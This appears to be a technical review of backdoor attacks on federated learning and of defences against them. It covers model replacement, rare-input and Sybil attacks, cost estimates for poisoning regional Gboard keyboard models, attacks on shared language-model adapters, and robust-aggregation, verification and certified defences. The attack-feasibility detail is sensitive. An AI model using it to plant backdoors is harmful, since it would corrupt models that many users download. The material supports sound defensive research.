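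In a footnote, Sun and colleagues point out that a realistic phone system might have ten million devices or more. With ten million devices, an attacker would need 100,000 phones to control 1% of the system, or 33,000 to control 0.33%.

A year later, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that attackers can choose easier targets. Their backdoors affect rare but realistic inputs, so few honest users have examples on their phones that would correct the model. In one test, the model learned to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10, the image dataset used, has many planes but none from Southwest. In another test, the model learned to treat positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

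These backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious, across five tasks with 200 to 80,000 simulated participants. With few attackers, the backdoor took longer to develop but still appeared if training continued long enough. Giving half of the rare pictures to honest participants, with correct labels, weakened the attack but did not stop it.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that such backdoors are hard to rule out. Suppose small changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ would make the model misclassify each of a set $D_{\text{edge}}$ of rare inputs as the attacker wants. Then, under certain conditions, the attacker can get the same answers on the unchanged inputs by altering one layer's weights $W$ by at most

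$$\|W - W'\| \le \varepsilon \, \frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how distinctly that layer represents the different examples. So if a model is easy to fool with adversarial examples ($\varepsilon$ is small), a small change to its weights can hide a backdoor.

The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, which is unrealistic for a model trained on millions of phones. It also proves only that suitable weights exist, so an attacker would still have to make the shared model end up with those weights after averaging.

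### The argument from production systems

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made the strongest case that researchers had exaggerated the danger. Earlier studies of attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy often assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

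Shejwalkar and colleagues draw on surveys and discussions with specialists to propose much lower limits of 0.1% of devices for an attacker who controls only data and 0.01% for one who controls the code. Controlling code is harder because the attacker has to break into each phone or buy it, at about $25 each, and then bypass its protections. The attacker would also have to avoid Android's abuse checks and keep their software compatible with every update of the app. Someone with that much access to other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords.

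The cost of controlling these percentages of devices depends on how many devices are available to train the model. For a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. But Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and regions. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 830,000 devices were available to train the European Portuguese model. For that model, 0.01% is 83 phones, or about $2,100 before labour and software. Influencing one country's keyboard is therefore far easier than influencing everybody's.

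The argument about stealing passwords also assumes that the attacker wants money. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to influence opinion, since a suggested word can affect what people think of a person, a brand or an event. A political group or a government might pay for such an attack even if it earned nothing from it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attackers within the proposed limits did modest damage even when the server used a plain average. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with data-only attackers and to 82.9% with attackers who controlled the code. The paper's figures for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, are inconsistent. The losses are 2 points from data-only attackers and 10 points from those who controlled the code in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 points respectively in the detailed results.

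These experiments did not test backdoors. The attackers tried to make the model worse at everything, and the experiments measured the highest accuracy it reached at any point in training. If the model had already done well, an attack that wrecked it in a late round would barely affect that measure. The measure is reasonable for a developer who can keep the best version and discard the rest. But keeping the most accurate version gives no protection against a backdoor, because a backdoored model stays accurate on ordinary inputs and could well be the version the developer keeps.

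Shejwalkar and colleagues say the damage is low because most rounds include no compromised phones. That helps less against model replacement, which needs only one round. They acknowledge that when the server uses a plain average and selects a single attacker who controls the code, one sufficiently enlarged update can completely poison the model. The size of the population affects how long this attacker waits to be selected, and limits on the size of updates determine whether the attack works.

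Researchers still disagree about which attacks are realistic. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) consider model replacement less realistic than sending poisoned updates over many rounds, because replacement typically requires highly privileged access.

An attacker who buys a phone and takes full control of it still can't make the server choose that phone repeatedly. Wehbi and colleagues note that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between rounds. To illustrate their defence, they use an example in which 10 of the 30 participants are malicious, a share hundreds of times higher than the limits proposed for production systems.

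### An attacker with only bad data

An attacker who controls only the data on a phone can't scale up the update the phone sends, so the phone's influence depends on how often the server chooses it and how many other phones take part in each round. Adding up the phone's share of the average over all the rounds it joins gives a rough way to compare systems.

In a laboratory test with ten devices a round and the attacker in 100 rounds, the attacker's share is one tenth each time, for a total of 10. If 1,000 phones were instead chosen at random from a million in each of 2,000 rounds, one phone would take part twice on average, with a share of 0.001 each time, for a total of 0.002. The laboratory attacker's influence is 5,000 times as large in this example, which is an illustration and not a measurement.

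For $N$ phones, $m$ of them in each round and $T$ rounds, the expected total is

$$T \cdot \frac{m}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{m} = \frac{T}{N}$$

The number of phones per round doesn't change one phone's average influence on the shared model over many rounds, because larger rounds include each phone more often but give each of its updates less weight.

Xu and colleagues published the figures needed to do this for real Gboard models. The server waited for at least 6,500 phones in each round. The last two columns below assume exactly 6,500 phones, chosen at random and weighted equally.

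| System | Phones | Rounds | Expected appearances of one phone | Total share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory, attacker in every round | Any number, ten per round | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Illustration | 1 million | 2,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Gboard, European Portuguese | 0.83 million | 530 | 4.2 | 0.0006 |
| Gboard, Brazilian Portuguese | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 1.4 | 0.0002 |
| Gboard, US English (with secure aggregation) | 15 million | 1,360 | 0.6 | 0.00009 |

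Real phones can take part only while charging and on an unmetered network, so participation isn't random, and a phone that is always plugged in could be chosen more often than average. In the next-word models that Xu and colleagues list, no phone took part more than eight times, which would give a total of at most about 0.0012.

Suppose the attacker's local training moves the phone's copy all the way to the backdoored weights each time. If we ignore how honest phones respond, each round in the laboratory closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the shared model and the backdoored one. After 100 rounds, $0.9^{100}$, or 0.003%, of the gap is left. In the illustration, the phone's two appearances leave 99.8% of the gap.

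Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with 100 participants, ten per round, and one attacker. When the attacker took part once without enlarging the update, the backdoor worked on an average of 0.07% to 2.7% of pictures, depending on the dataset. When the attacker took part in all 200 rounds, still without enlarging the updates, the backdoor worked on 86% to 99%. It also worked on about 99% after a single enlarged update, although the paper lists identical figures for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST across all eight triggers, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

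Standard federated averaging gives more weight to phones with more examples, so an attacker who controls only a phone's data might gain influence by adding more of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could realistically store up to 100 times as much data as the average phone. In a round of 1,000 phones, that would raise the phone's share of the weight from 0.1% to about 9%. If the phone took part in two rounds, its shares would add up to about 18% instead of 0.2%. A server can prevent this by capping the number of examples it counts from each phone or by weighting all phones equally, as the Gboard algorithm does.

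The choice of backdoor also matters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, data-only attackers did best with a mixture of rare and ordinary pictures. Using too few rare pictures, or only rare ones, made the backdoor weak. This may explain why earlier data-only attacks did so badly. But the attackers in Wang and colleagues' experiments took part in one round out of ten, with as few as ten participants per round, so they had far more influence than one phone would have on Gboard.

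### One person with thousands of devices

All these calculations assume an attacker has one phone. An attacker can control many by buying them, infecting other people's phones with malware, or compromising a software component that popular apps include. They might also write a program that imitates the app and registers as thousands of separate phones. Security researchers call an attack with many false identities a Sybil attack.

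Privacy protections make this harder to notice. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes phone-based federated learning as having a server that doesn't address phones by individual identifiers and can't look at their data. Two thousand phones with the same poisoned photos might therefore appear to belong to two thousand ordinary owners. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave fake accounts out of their analysis. They argue that a company facing millions of them should fix its device checks before using federated learning.

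With $K$ fake phones among $N$ real ones, the attacker's expected total share becomes

$$\frac{K\,T}{N + K}$$

In the illustration with a million phones and 2,000 rounds, 5,000 fake phones raise the total from 0.002 to about 10, the same as in the laboratory. These phones make up 0.5% of the population, the lower end of the range in which the rare-input backdoors worked. Buying 5,000 real phones at $25 each would cost $125,000, and imitation phones could cost much less if the server accepted them.

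The same total doesn't guarantee the same result, because honest phones erase part of the backdoor in every round. Suppose the attacker closes a fraction $f$ of the remaining gap in each round and honest training undoes a fraction $e$ of the progress so far. The backdoor then settles at a strength of

$$\frac{f}{f + e}$$

where 1 means that the attacker has fully succeeded. If $e$ is 1%, the laboratory attacker with $f = 0.1$ reaches 0.91. The 5,000 fake phones supply about five of the 1,000 phones in each round, so $f$ is 0.005 and the backdoor settles at 0.33. The erasure rate here is invented, and a backdoor's success rate doesn't have to follow its strength in a straight line. But the model suggests why rare triggers help so much: if honest phones erase only 0.1% per round, the fake phones reach 0.83.

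Fake phones also help an attacker who controls the code. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, attackers in the same round divided the malicious update between them. If a round has 1,000 phones whose updates count equally, one attacker has to multiply the desired change by 1,000, but ten attackers need to multiply it by only 100 each. This makes each update less conspicuous and may bring it under a size limit.

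Some limits on participation work only if the phone enforces them. Gboard uses a timer on the device to make it wait before taking part again, which is between two and six days for the models that Xu and colleagues list. The timer is meant to protect privacy, and the formal privacy guarantee covers only phones that follow the rules. Someone who had rewritten the app might be able to ignore the timer and offer the same phone for every round, although the server would still have to choose it.

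### Language models that phones fine-tune together

Model replacement works on any set of numbers that a server averages, including a language model's adapters. If phones send LoRA's two matrices and the server averages each one separately, an attacker can enlarge the change to each matrix so that both averages come out as intended. Everyone then receives the attacker's adapter, even though the original model hasn't changed. The attack still requires the server to accept updates of any size and the honest updates to nearly cancel out.

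Poisoned data could reach such a model without fake phones if the same bad examples reached many honest phones. The attack mentioned earlier, which poisoned 2% of every participant's examples, worked this way, so every phone in the round contributed a little to the backdoor. If the poisoned examples' influence is proportional to their share of the data, this corresponds to $f = 0.02$ in the formula above, four times the influence of the 5,000 fake phones.

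To influence a keyboard that learns from what people type, an attacker would have to persuade a large part of the population to type the same thing. A catchphrase or chain message might get enough people to type a harmless sentence, but 2% of everything people type is a large amount of text. An assistant that also trained on messages its owners receive would be much easier to influence, because the attacker could send them examples in bulk.

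## What the server can do about a malicious update

If a server averages the updates it receives, an attacker who controls a single phone can choose the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for any rule that adds up the updates with fixed, non-zero weights. To stop such an attacker, the server has to limit the updates or throw some away, and either can hurt honest users. Many defences also require the server to inspect each phone's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

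### Limiting the size of each update

Norm clipping shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit $S$:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1, \, \|\Delta_k\|/S\right)}$$

The server can scale down only updates larger than $S$, reducing them to size $S$ without changing their direction. If it weights $m$ phones equally, one phone can move the average by at most $S/m$.

In the earlier example of model replacement with ten phones, the attacker enlarged a change of 0.30 to 3.00. With $S = 0.30$, the server shrinks it back to 0.30, and the average moves by 0.03. The attacker then needs at least ten rounds to move the average by the full 0.30, or 1,000 rounds if each has 1,000 phones, even if honest training undoes none of the progress. No phone took part more than eight times in training the Gboard models described earlier.

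The limit on an update's size has to be tight. In the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues, about 90% of honest updates had a size below 2 in most rounds. A limit of 3 hardly affected ordinary accuracy and stopped an attacker who took part in every round, knew the limit and trained the backdoor to fit within it. A limit of 5 wasn't tight enough. Sun and colleagues offer no method for choosing the limit on a new task.

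Clipping doesn't stop backdoors that need only a small change to the model, such as one that makes it predict a common word after an unusual trigger. It is also less effective against many phones working together, since $K$ attackers can move the average by $KS/m$. Clipping affects honest users little, because an unusually large honest update is scaled down but still counts. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping was as effective as far more complicated rules against attacks that lower overall accuracy.

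### Adding noise

The server can also add random noise to the average to mask any malicious change that remains after clipping. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested this with one attacker in every round. The middle columns show how often the backdoor worked. "Central privacy" means the server adds enough noise for a formal privacy guarantee.

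| Task | No defence | Clipping | Clipping, a little noise | Central privacy | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, central privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 88% | 37% | 16% | 6% | 92% | 78% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% | 84% | 78% |
| Positive or negative tweets | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% | 80% | 55% |
| Next word (Reddit) | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% | 39–50% | about 20% | 16% |

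The defences worked worst on next-word prediction, the task closest to what a phone keyboard does. Naseri and colleagues call the loss of ordinary accuracy slight, but that is hard to accept for the tweets, where guessing would get about half right. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that settings strict enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. At milder settings, the attack still worked when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were malicious.

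Differential privacy does limit what one phone can achieve, whatever it sends, provided the server enforces the clipping. If $P$ is the probability of some outcome without that phone, the probability with it is at most

$$e^{\epsilon} P + \delta$$

where $\epsilon$ and the very small $\delta$ describe the strength of the guarantee. Suppose an honestly trained model would have a 1% chance of completing "pasta from Astoria is" with the attacker's word. With $\epsilon = 3$, one malicious phone could raise that to about 20%. For two phones the factor is $e^6$, or about 400, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

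Phones can add the noise themselves, so that the server doesn't see their exact updates. An attacker who controls a phone can skip this step. Naseri and colleagues found that the backdoor then worked better than with no defence, presumably because only the honest updates were noisy.

### Taking the median

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that ignores extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two such statistics. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.

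They proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, the trimmed mean's error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

with $n$ examples on each of $m$ devices and a share $\alpha$ of malicious devices. The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data. With 1,000 devices, the attackers' term is smaller than this as long as they make up less than about 3%, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that all devices draw their examples from the same distribution, which isn't true of people's photos or messages.

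An attacker can get past both rules by sending values within the range of the honest ones. Suppose nine honest phones send changes of −0.08, −0.06 and so on up to 0.08 for one weight. The median is 0. If the attacker sends 0.08, the median of the ten values becomes 0.01. This shift is small, but the attacker can choose its direction for every weight, and shifting a million weights by 0.01 each produces a change with a Euclidean norm of 10. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without stronger assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of weights.

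Taking the median also makes the model worse for people who type rare words. If only one phone in ten uses the word "Astoria", the other nine send no change for the weights that represent it. The median is then zero every time, so the model never learns the word, whether it comes from an attacker's planted sentence or from people who live in Astoria.

### Choosing updates that agree

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates. For $n$ updates, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, each one gets the score

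$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires $n$ to be greater than $2f + 2$.

Counting only the distances to the closest updates prevents a trick by two attackers. If the score included all distances, one attacker could send a huge update that moved the average far from the honest updates. The other could then send that average, and the server would choose it because it has the smallest total squared distance to the rest.

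With seven phones, two of them controlled by attackers, Krum scores each update against its three nearest neighbours. If the honest phones send 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the middle update scores 0.0006. If both attackers send 3.50, their updates score about 18 each, because each has only one neighbour close to it.

Krum throws away the work of every phone but one. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of these rules on CIFAR-10, with the pictures spread unevenly over 1,000 devices:

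| Rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Both forms of Krum compare every pair of updates. For the 6,500 phones in a Gboard round, that means about 21 million comparisons, each over every weight in the model.

Developers used Multi-Krum for years without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied the first one. They measure a rule's worst-case error by

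$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|F - \bar{x}\|^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $F$ is the combined update, $H$ is the set of honest phones, $x_i$ is an honest update and $\bar{x}$ is the honest average. For 100 updates, ten of them malicious, their bounds put $\kappa^*$ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages 90 updates.

The guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the result relative to the spread of the honest updates, so an attacker can move it further when honest users differ more.

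### Honest users who look like attackers

A filter that removes outlying updates will also tend to remove those from honest users with unusual data, such as someone who writes in a mixture of Spanish and Tagalog or photographs mostly X-ray images. Average accuracy can hide this, because the model may still work well for everyone whose updates passed the filter.

Clustering defences, which group similar updates, trust the largest group and treat the rest as suspect, can mistake honest devices for malicious ones. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) compared several of these defences using 20 simulated devices, four of them malicious, with data split unevenly between devices. FLAME, an earlier defence that combines clustering with clipping and noise, caught nearly every attacker but also flagged 31% to 32% of the honest devices, or about five of the 16.

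Compared with plain averaging, FLAME cut the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 1.8%, averaged over three attacks, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 90.1% to 83.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 56.8%. (The paper gives smaller losses of 4.35 and 9.93 points because it compares FLAME with FedSurrogate.) When the devices had similar data, FLAME reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3.6 points, about half as much.

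FedSurrogate is designed to make fewer such mistakes. It finds the five layers in which the devices' updates differ most in direction, and clusters the devices using only those layers. It then checks each device's record from earlier rounds, returns some suspected devices to the trusted group and removes some devices from that group. For devices it still classifies as malicious, it replaces the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted device and gives the modified update less weight.

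When 20% of devices were attackers, this defence kept the backdoor's average success rate below 2% on every dataset and wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest devices. Ordinary accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. An attack that poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the share of honest devices wrongly flagged to 16.4% on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor still failed. The defence broke down with more attackers, and the backdoor's success rate reached 15% at 40% attackers and 75% at 45%.

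FedSurrogate would be hard to use with phones. Every simulated device took part in all 100 rounds, so the server could build a record for each one. A Gboard phone takes part a few times at most, and the server would have to recognise it when it came back. The paper's description also contradicts itself, since it says honest devices get high alignment scores, but the method it describes returns low-scoring suspects to the trusted group.

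### When the server sees only the sum

Updates can reveal the data used to compute them, so some systems use secure aggregation. In a simple version, two phones agree on a random number, say 7. One phone adds it to an update of 0.02 and sends 7.02. The other subtracts it from an update of 3.00 and sends −4.00. The server adds these to get 3.02, the correct sum, but can't detect that one update was 150 times as large as the other. Real protocols do this for every weight and among many phones.

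The server therefore can't clip individual updates, take their median or cluster them. It can instruct each phone to clip its own update, but an attacker who has rewritten the app will ignore the instruction. Naseri and colleagues write that the server does the clipping in central differential privacy, but their pseudocode has each participant do it. Only clipping by the server works against an attacker who controls the code on the phone.

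Each phone can attach a range proof, a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the size limit. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs exist but that making them efficient enough was still a research problem. Even a perfect proof only enforces the same limit as clipping, so an attacker can still send a harmful update of size $S$. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) goes beyond a size limit by combining secure aggregation with Multi-Krum.

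The server can also split the phones into groups, use secure aggregation to average the updates within each group, and take the median of those averages. But with 1,000 phones in 20 groups of 50, ten attackers, or 1% of the phones, could control the median if each were in a different group. Yin and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier method of this kind, which fails if every group contains a malicious machine. With 200 groups of five, an attacker would need 100 phones to control the median, but a sum over only five people protects their privacy much less.

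### Asking other phones to check the result

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) tests the shared model on users' phones instead of inspecting updates. After each round, the server sends the new model to a random set of phones, along with the most recent versions that passed the check. Each phone runs them all on its own labelled data and records how the error rate for each class changed from one version to the next. If the latest change is unusual, the phone votes to reject the new model. The server discards the round if at least $q$ phones vote to reject.

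Malicious phones can vote too, and some honest phones have too little data to judge. If $n_M$ of $n$ voters are malicious and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly, the quorum has to satisfy

$$n_M + (1-\rho)(n - n_M) < q \le \rho(n - n_M)$$

With ten voters, two of them malicious, and $\rho = 0.9$, any quorum from three to seven works. If four of the ten are malicious, only a quorum of five works.

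In tests with ten voters, a quorum of five and a history of 20 rounds, BaFFLe caught every one-round model replacement. It rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server did the checking alone, using its own data, it rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds on CIFAR-10. With a history of ten rounds, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. Each result rests on only about 15 attacks. A backdoor that grew slowly over many rounds would change the error rates less in each round and should be harder to notice.

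BaFFLe works with secure aggregation and doesn't single out unusual users, but a false alarm wastes the whole round's work. An attacker can exploit this. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round has 1,000 phones, about one round in ten contains an attacker, and the server would have to discard all of those rounds without learning whom to exclude. Checking also takes a lot of data, about 880 MB for the new version and 21 earlier versions of a model with ten million weights.

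### Proving that approved code ran

With remote attestation, secure hardware in the phone signs a statement of which program is running, using a key that the owner can't extract. If the signature also covers the update, the server can reject any update that the approved training code didn't produce. This stops the attacker from enlarging an update and lets the server rely on the phone to clip its own updates, even under secure aggregation.

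An attacker can still feed bad examples to the approved code, although that attack is much weaker. Attesting a whole training run is also difficult because a phone's trusted execution environment is limited. A simpler check confirms that the app and operating system are unmodified when the phone connects, but it doesn't prove how the phone computed the update. Either check would shut out honest owners of old or modified phones.

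### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one such defence. After every round, the server clips the weights of the whole shared model and adds noise to them. When training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input.

For a single attacker, the prediction can't change if the trigger added to the training examples is smaller than

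$$r = \frac{\sigma}{L \, p \gamma \tau \eta \, q} \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{v_1} - \sqrt{v_2})^2\right)}{2P}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the attacked round, and $L$ measures how much the gradient changes when the data changes. The attacker trains for $\tau$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ on data in which a share $q$ of the examples is poisoned, then multiplies the resulting update by $\gamma$. This update has weight $p$ in the average. The two most popular answers get shares $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the votes. $P$ shrinks with each later round of clean training, which improves the guarantee.

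Xie and colleagues note that more phones strengthen the guarantee by lowering $p$, but this holds only if $\gamma$ stays fixed. In model replacement, the attacker sets $\gamma$ to $1/p$, so $p\gamma$ equals 1 however many phones there are.

The proof also assumes that the attack happens in one round and that the loss is convex (its graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl). Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model. The value of $L$ in those experiments covers changes to the input but not to its label, although most backdoors depend on false labels. The noise lowers accuracy too. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.6% for plain averaging. A phone would also have to store 1,000 copies of the model or recreate them for every prediction.

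Voting between separately trained models needs fewer assumptions. The server divides the devices into groups, each group trains its own model, and the models vote. A malicious device can corrupt only its own group's model, no matter what it sends or how often. Suppose 15 of 20 models vote "receipt" and four vote "cat", a lead of 11. Each attacker can switch one vote from "receipt" to "cat", so five attackers can't change the answer.

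Groups chosen at random can lack examples of some classes, which makes their votes unreliable. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each device's first update to estimate what kind of data it has, then puts devices with different kinds of data in every group. In a test with 100 simulated devices in 20 groups, where each device had 50 handwritten digits of only two kinds, CARVY-FL guaranteed more than 80% accuracy with up to five attackers, compared with two for random grouping.

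In tests with real backdoor attacks, CARVY-FL also did better with six or eight attackers, but in some cases it did worse with ten or eleven, when the attackers could occupy half the groups. Its guarantee also has a gap, because the proof assumes that each attacker influences only one group, but a malicious first update could affect how the server groups the honest devices. Random grouping by device number doesn't have this problem.

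The guarantee depends on the number of groups, so tolerating five attackers among 100 devices does not mean tolerating 5% of all phones. Twenty groups can never tolerate more than ten attackers, even with a million phones. To tolerate 1,000 attackers, the developer would have to train at least 2,000 models and run them all for every prediction.

### What deployed systems use

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, wrote that plain averaging was the only rule federated learning applications used in practice. Gboard now uses differential privacy, which combines clipping with noise and so also limits what a malicious phone can do. It's unclear whether any phone system now uses medians, Krum, clustering, votes by other phones or certified training.

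Gboard's US English model uses secure aggregation, so the server can't clip individual updates and the phones have to do it themselves. A rewritten app could skip the clipping, so the protection depends on how reliably Google can keep such apps out of training.

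## Whether retraining on a user's own data removes a backdoor

In most experiments, a backdoor in the shared model still works after ordinary fine-tuning on a phone owner's clean data, such as photos. If a malicious phone plants a backdoor and the server's defences miss it, every owner downloads the corrupted model. Resetting the last layer before retraining it weakens simple backdoors considerably, but an attacker who controls the training code on a few devices can build a backdoor that survives the reset.

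### What clean training changes

Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the owner's photos, and $g_{\text{hidden}}$ the gradient of the loss on the backdoor's task, such as labelling stickered pictures "receipts". One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the hidden task's loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{hidden}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_{\text{hidden}}$$

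If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at the hidden task and the backdoor fades. If they are at right angles, clean training does not affect the backdoor. If they point the same way, training on the owner's photos strengthens it.

The gradient from a user's clean data can easily be at right angles to the weight changes that created the backdoor, in which case retraining leaves those changes in place. Suppose one unit in the network is active only when a picture contains the attacker's trigger, a yellow sticker. On clean photos the unit's value is zero, so the gradient for every weight leading out of it is also zero. Those weights keep the attacker's values however many clean photos the phone trains on. A backdoored model is also usually accurate on clean photos from the start, which makes the loss and its gradient small.

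In a real network, a unit that responds to yellow stickers probably also responds to taxis and lemons, so retraining on clean photos will change some of the weights the backdoor depends on. Only experiments can show whether those weights change enough to remove the backdoor.

### One attacker with bad data

Qin, Yao and colleagues ran 600 experiments on this question in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023). They simulated 100 devices for CIFAR-10 and 200 for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and a tenth of the devices took part in each of 1,000 rounds. A single attacker joined every tenth round and could change only its own data. In three of the four attacks, half of the attacker's training pictures carried a trigger: a small grid in the corner, a faint Hello Kitty image or a wave pattern. The fourth used naturally unusual pictures, such as Southwest Airlines planes.

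They tested six ways to personalise a model. Four share the whole model between devices:

- ordinary fine-tuning after the federated training has finished
- Ditto and pFedMe, which train a personal model while keeping it close to the shared one
- FedEM, which mixes several shared models.

The other two keep part of the model private. In FedRep, each device has its own last layer. In FedBN, each has its own batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between the other layers.

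Sharing the whole model gave no reliable protection. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned for 5, 10, 20 and 50 epochs, the attack success rate stayed the same, although they ran this test only on the smaller of their two networks. pFedMe seemed more resistant with three epochs of local training per round, but the attack's success rose by about 15% when they used six.

They suggest that each device had too few clean pictures to repair the model. On CIFAR-10, a device had about 500 on average, ten times as many as the photo app's owner has corrected. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning did little against backdoors planted with a small share of poisoned data. Here, poisoned pictures made up only 0.55% of all the training pictures.

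Private layers helped much more. With FedRep, the Hello Kitty trigger worked less than 20% of the time and the other attacks less than 10%. Most pictures with the trigger still formed their own cluster in the network's features, which shows that the shared layers had learned the trigger. But the honest devices had trained their last layers only on clean data, so those layers never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

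FedBN also kept every attack's success rate below 20% on the larger network, ResNet-18, but only when the devices had different kinds of data. When the data were alike, the private layers became alike too, and the protection on that network disappeared. Keeping only the learned scaling factors private worked better than FedBN, while keeping only the running averages private let the Hello Kitty trigger reach a 90% success rate on ResNet-18.

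### Resetting the last layer

Based on these results, Qin and colleagues proposed Simple-Tuning, a defence that takes little computation. After federated training, each device replaces the last layer's weights with random ones and retrains that layer on its own data for ten epochs, leaving the rest of the network frozen. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for models trained with federated averaging.

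| Network and trigger | Shared model | Last layer retrained | Last layer reset, then retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, grid | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Hello Kitty | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, grid | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, Hello Kitty | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Retraining without the reset did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, as one would expect if clean pictures give no gradient to the weights that connect the trigger to the label. The reset deletes those weights, and it also raised ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3 percentage points in these four tests.

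The backdoor still worked nearly half the time on ResNet-18 with the Hello Kitty trigger, possibly because the shared layers had learned to produce similar features for pictures with the trigger and real examples of the target class. If the target class is receipts, a new last layer that learns to recognise receipts would then also classify a photo of a cat with the trigger as a receipt.

A reset is harder to recover from on a phone than in these tests if the app keeps the developer's albums, because the phone has to relearn all of them from 48 photos. It can't relearn an album if the owner has made no corrections for it. If the owner has replaced all the albums with new ones, the phone needs a new last layer anyway, which gives the benefit of a reset without any extra relearning. The developer could also reset the last layer before release and retrain it on trusted pictures, which should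 break the same connection without using any of the owner's data.

### A trigger designed to survive

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests a more powerful attacker, who controls both the data and the training on ten of 100 simulated devices. It introduces an attack, PFedBA, and compares it with five older ones using ten personalisation methods. The table gives attack success rates for fine-tuning and for FedRep, which keeps the last layers private. Fine-tuning lasted one epoch on Fashion-MNIST and N-BaIoT and five on the other datasets.

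| Dataset | Fine-tuning: older attacks | Fine-tuning: PFedBA | Private last layer: older attacks | Private last layer: PFedBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10.6–62.9% | 97.4% | 10.3–37.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7–64.3% | 98.7% | 11.3–73.7% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.7–82.0% | 100% | 3.3–88.3% | 99.9% |
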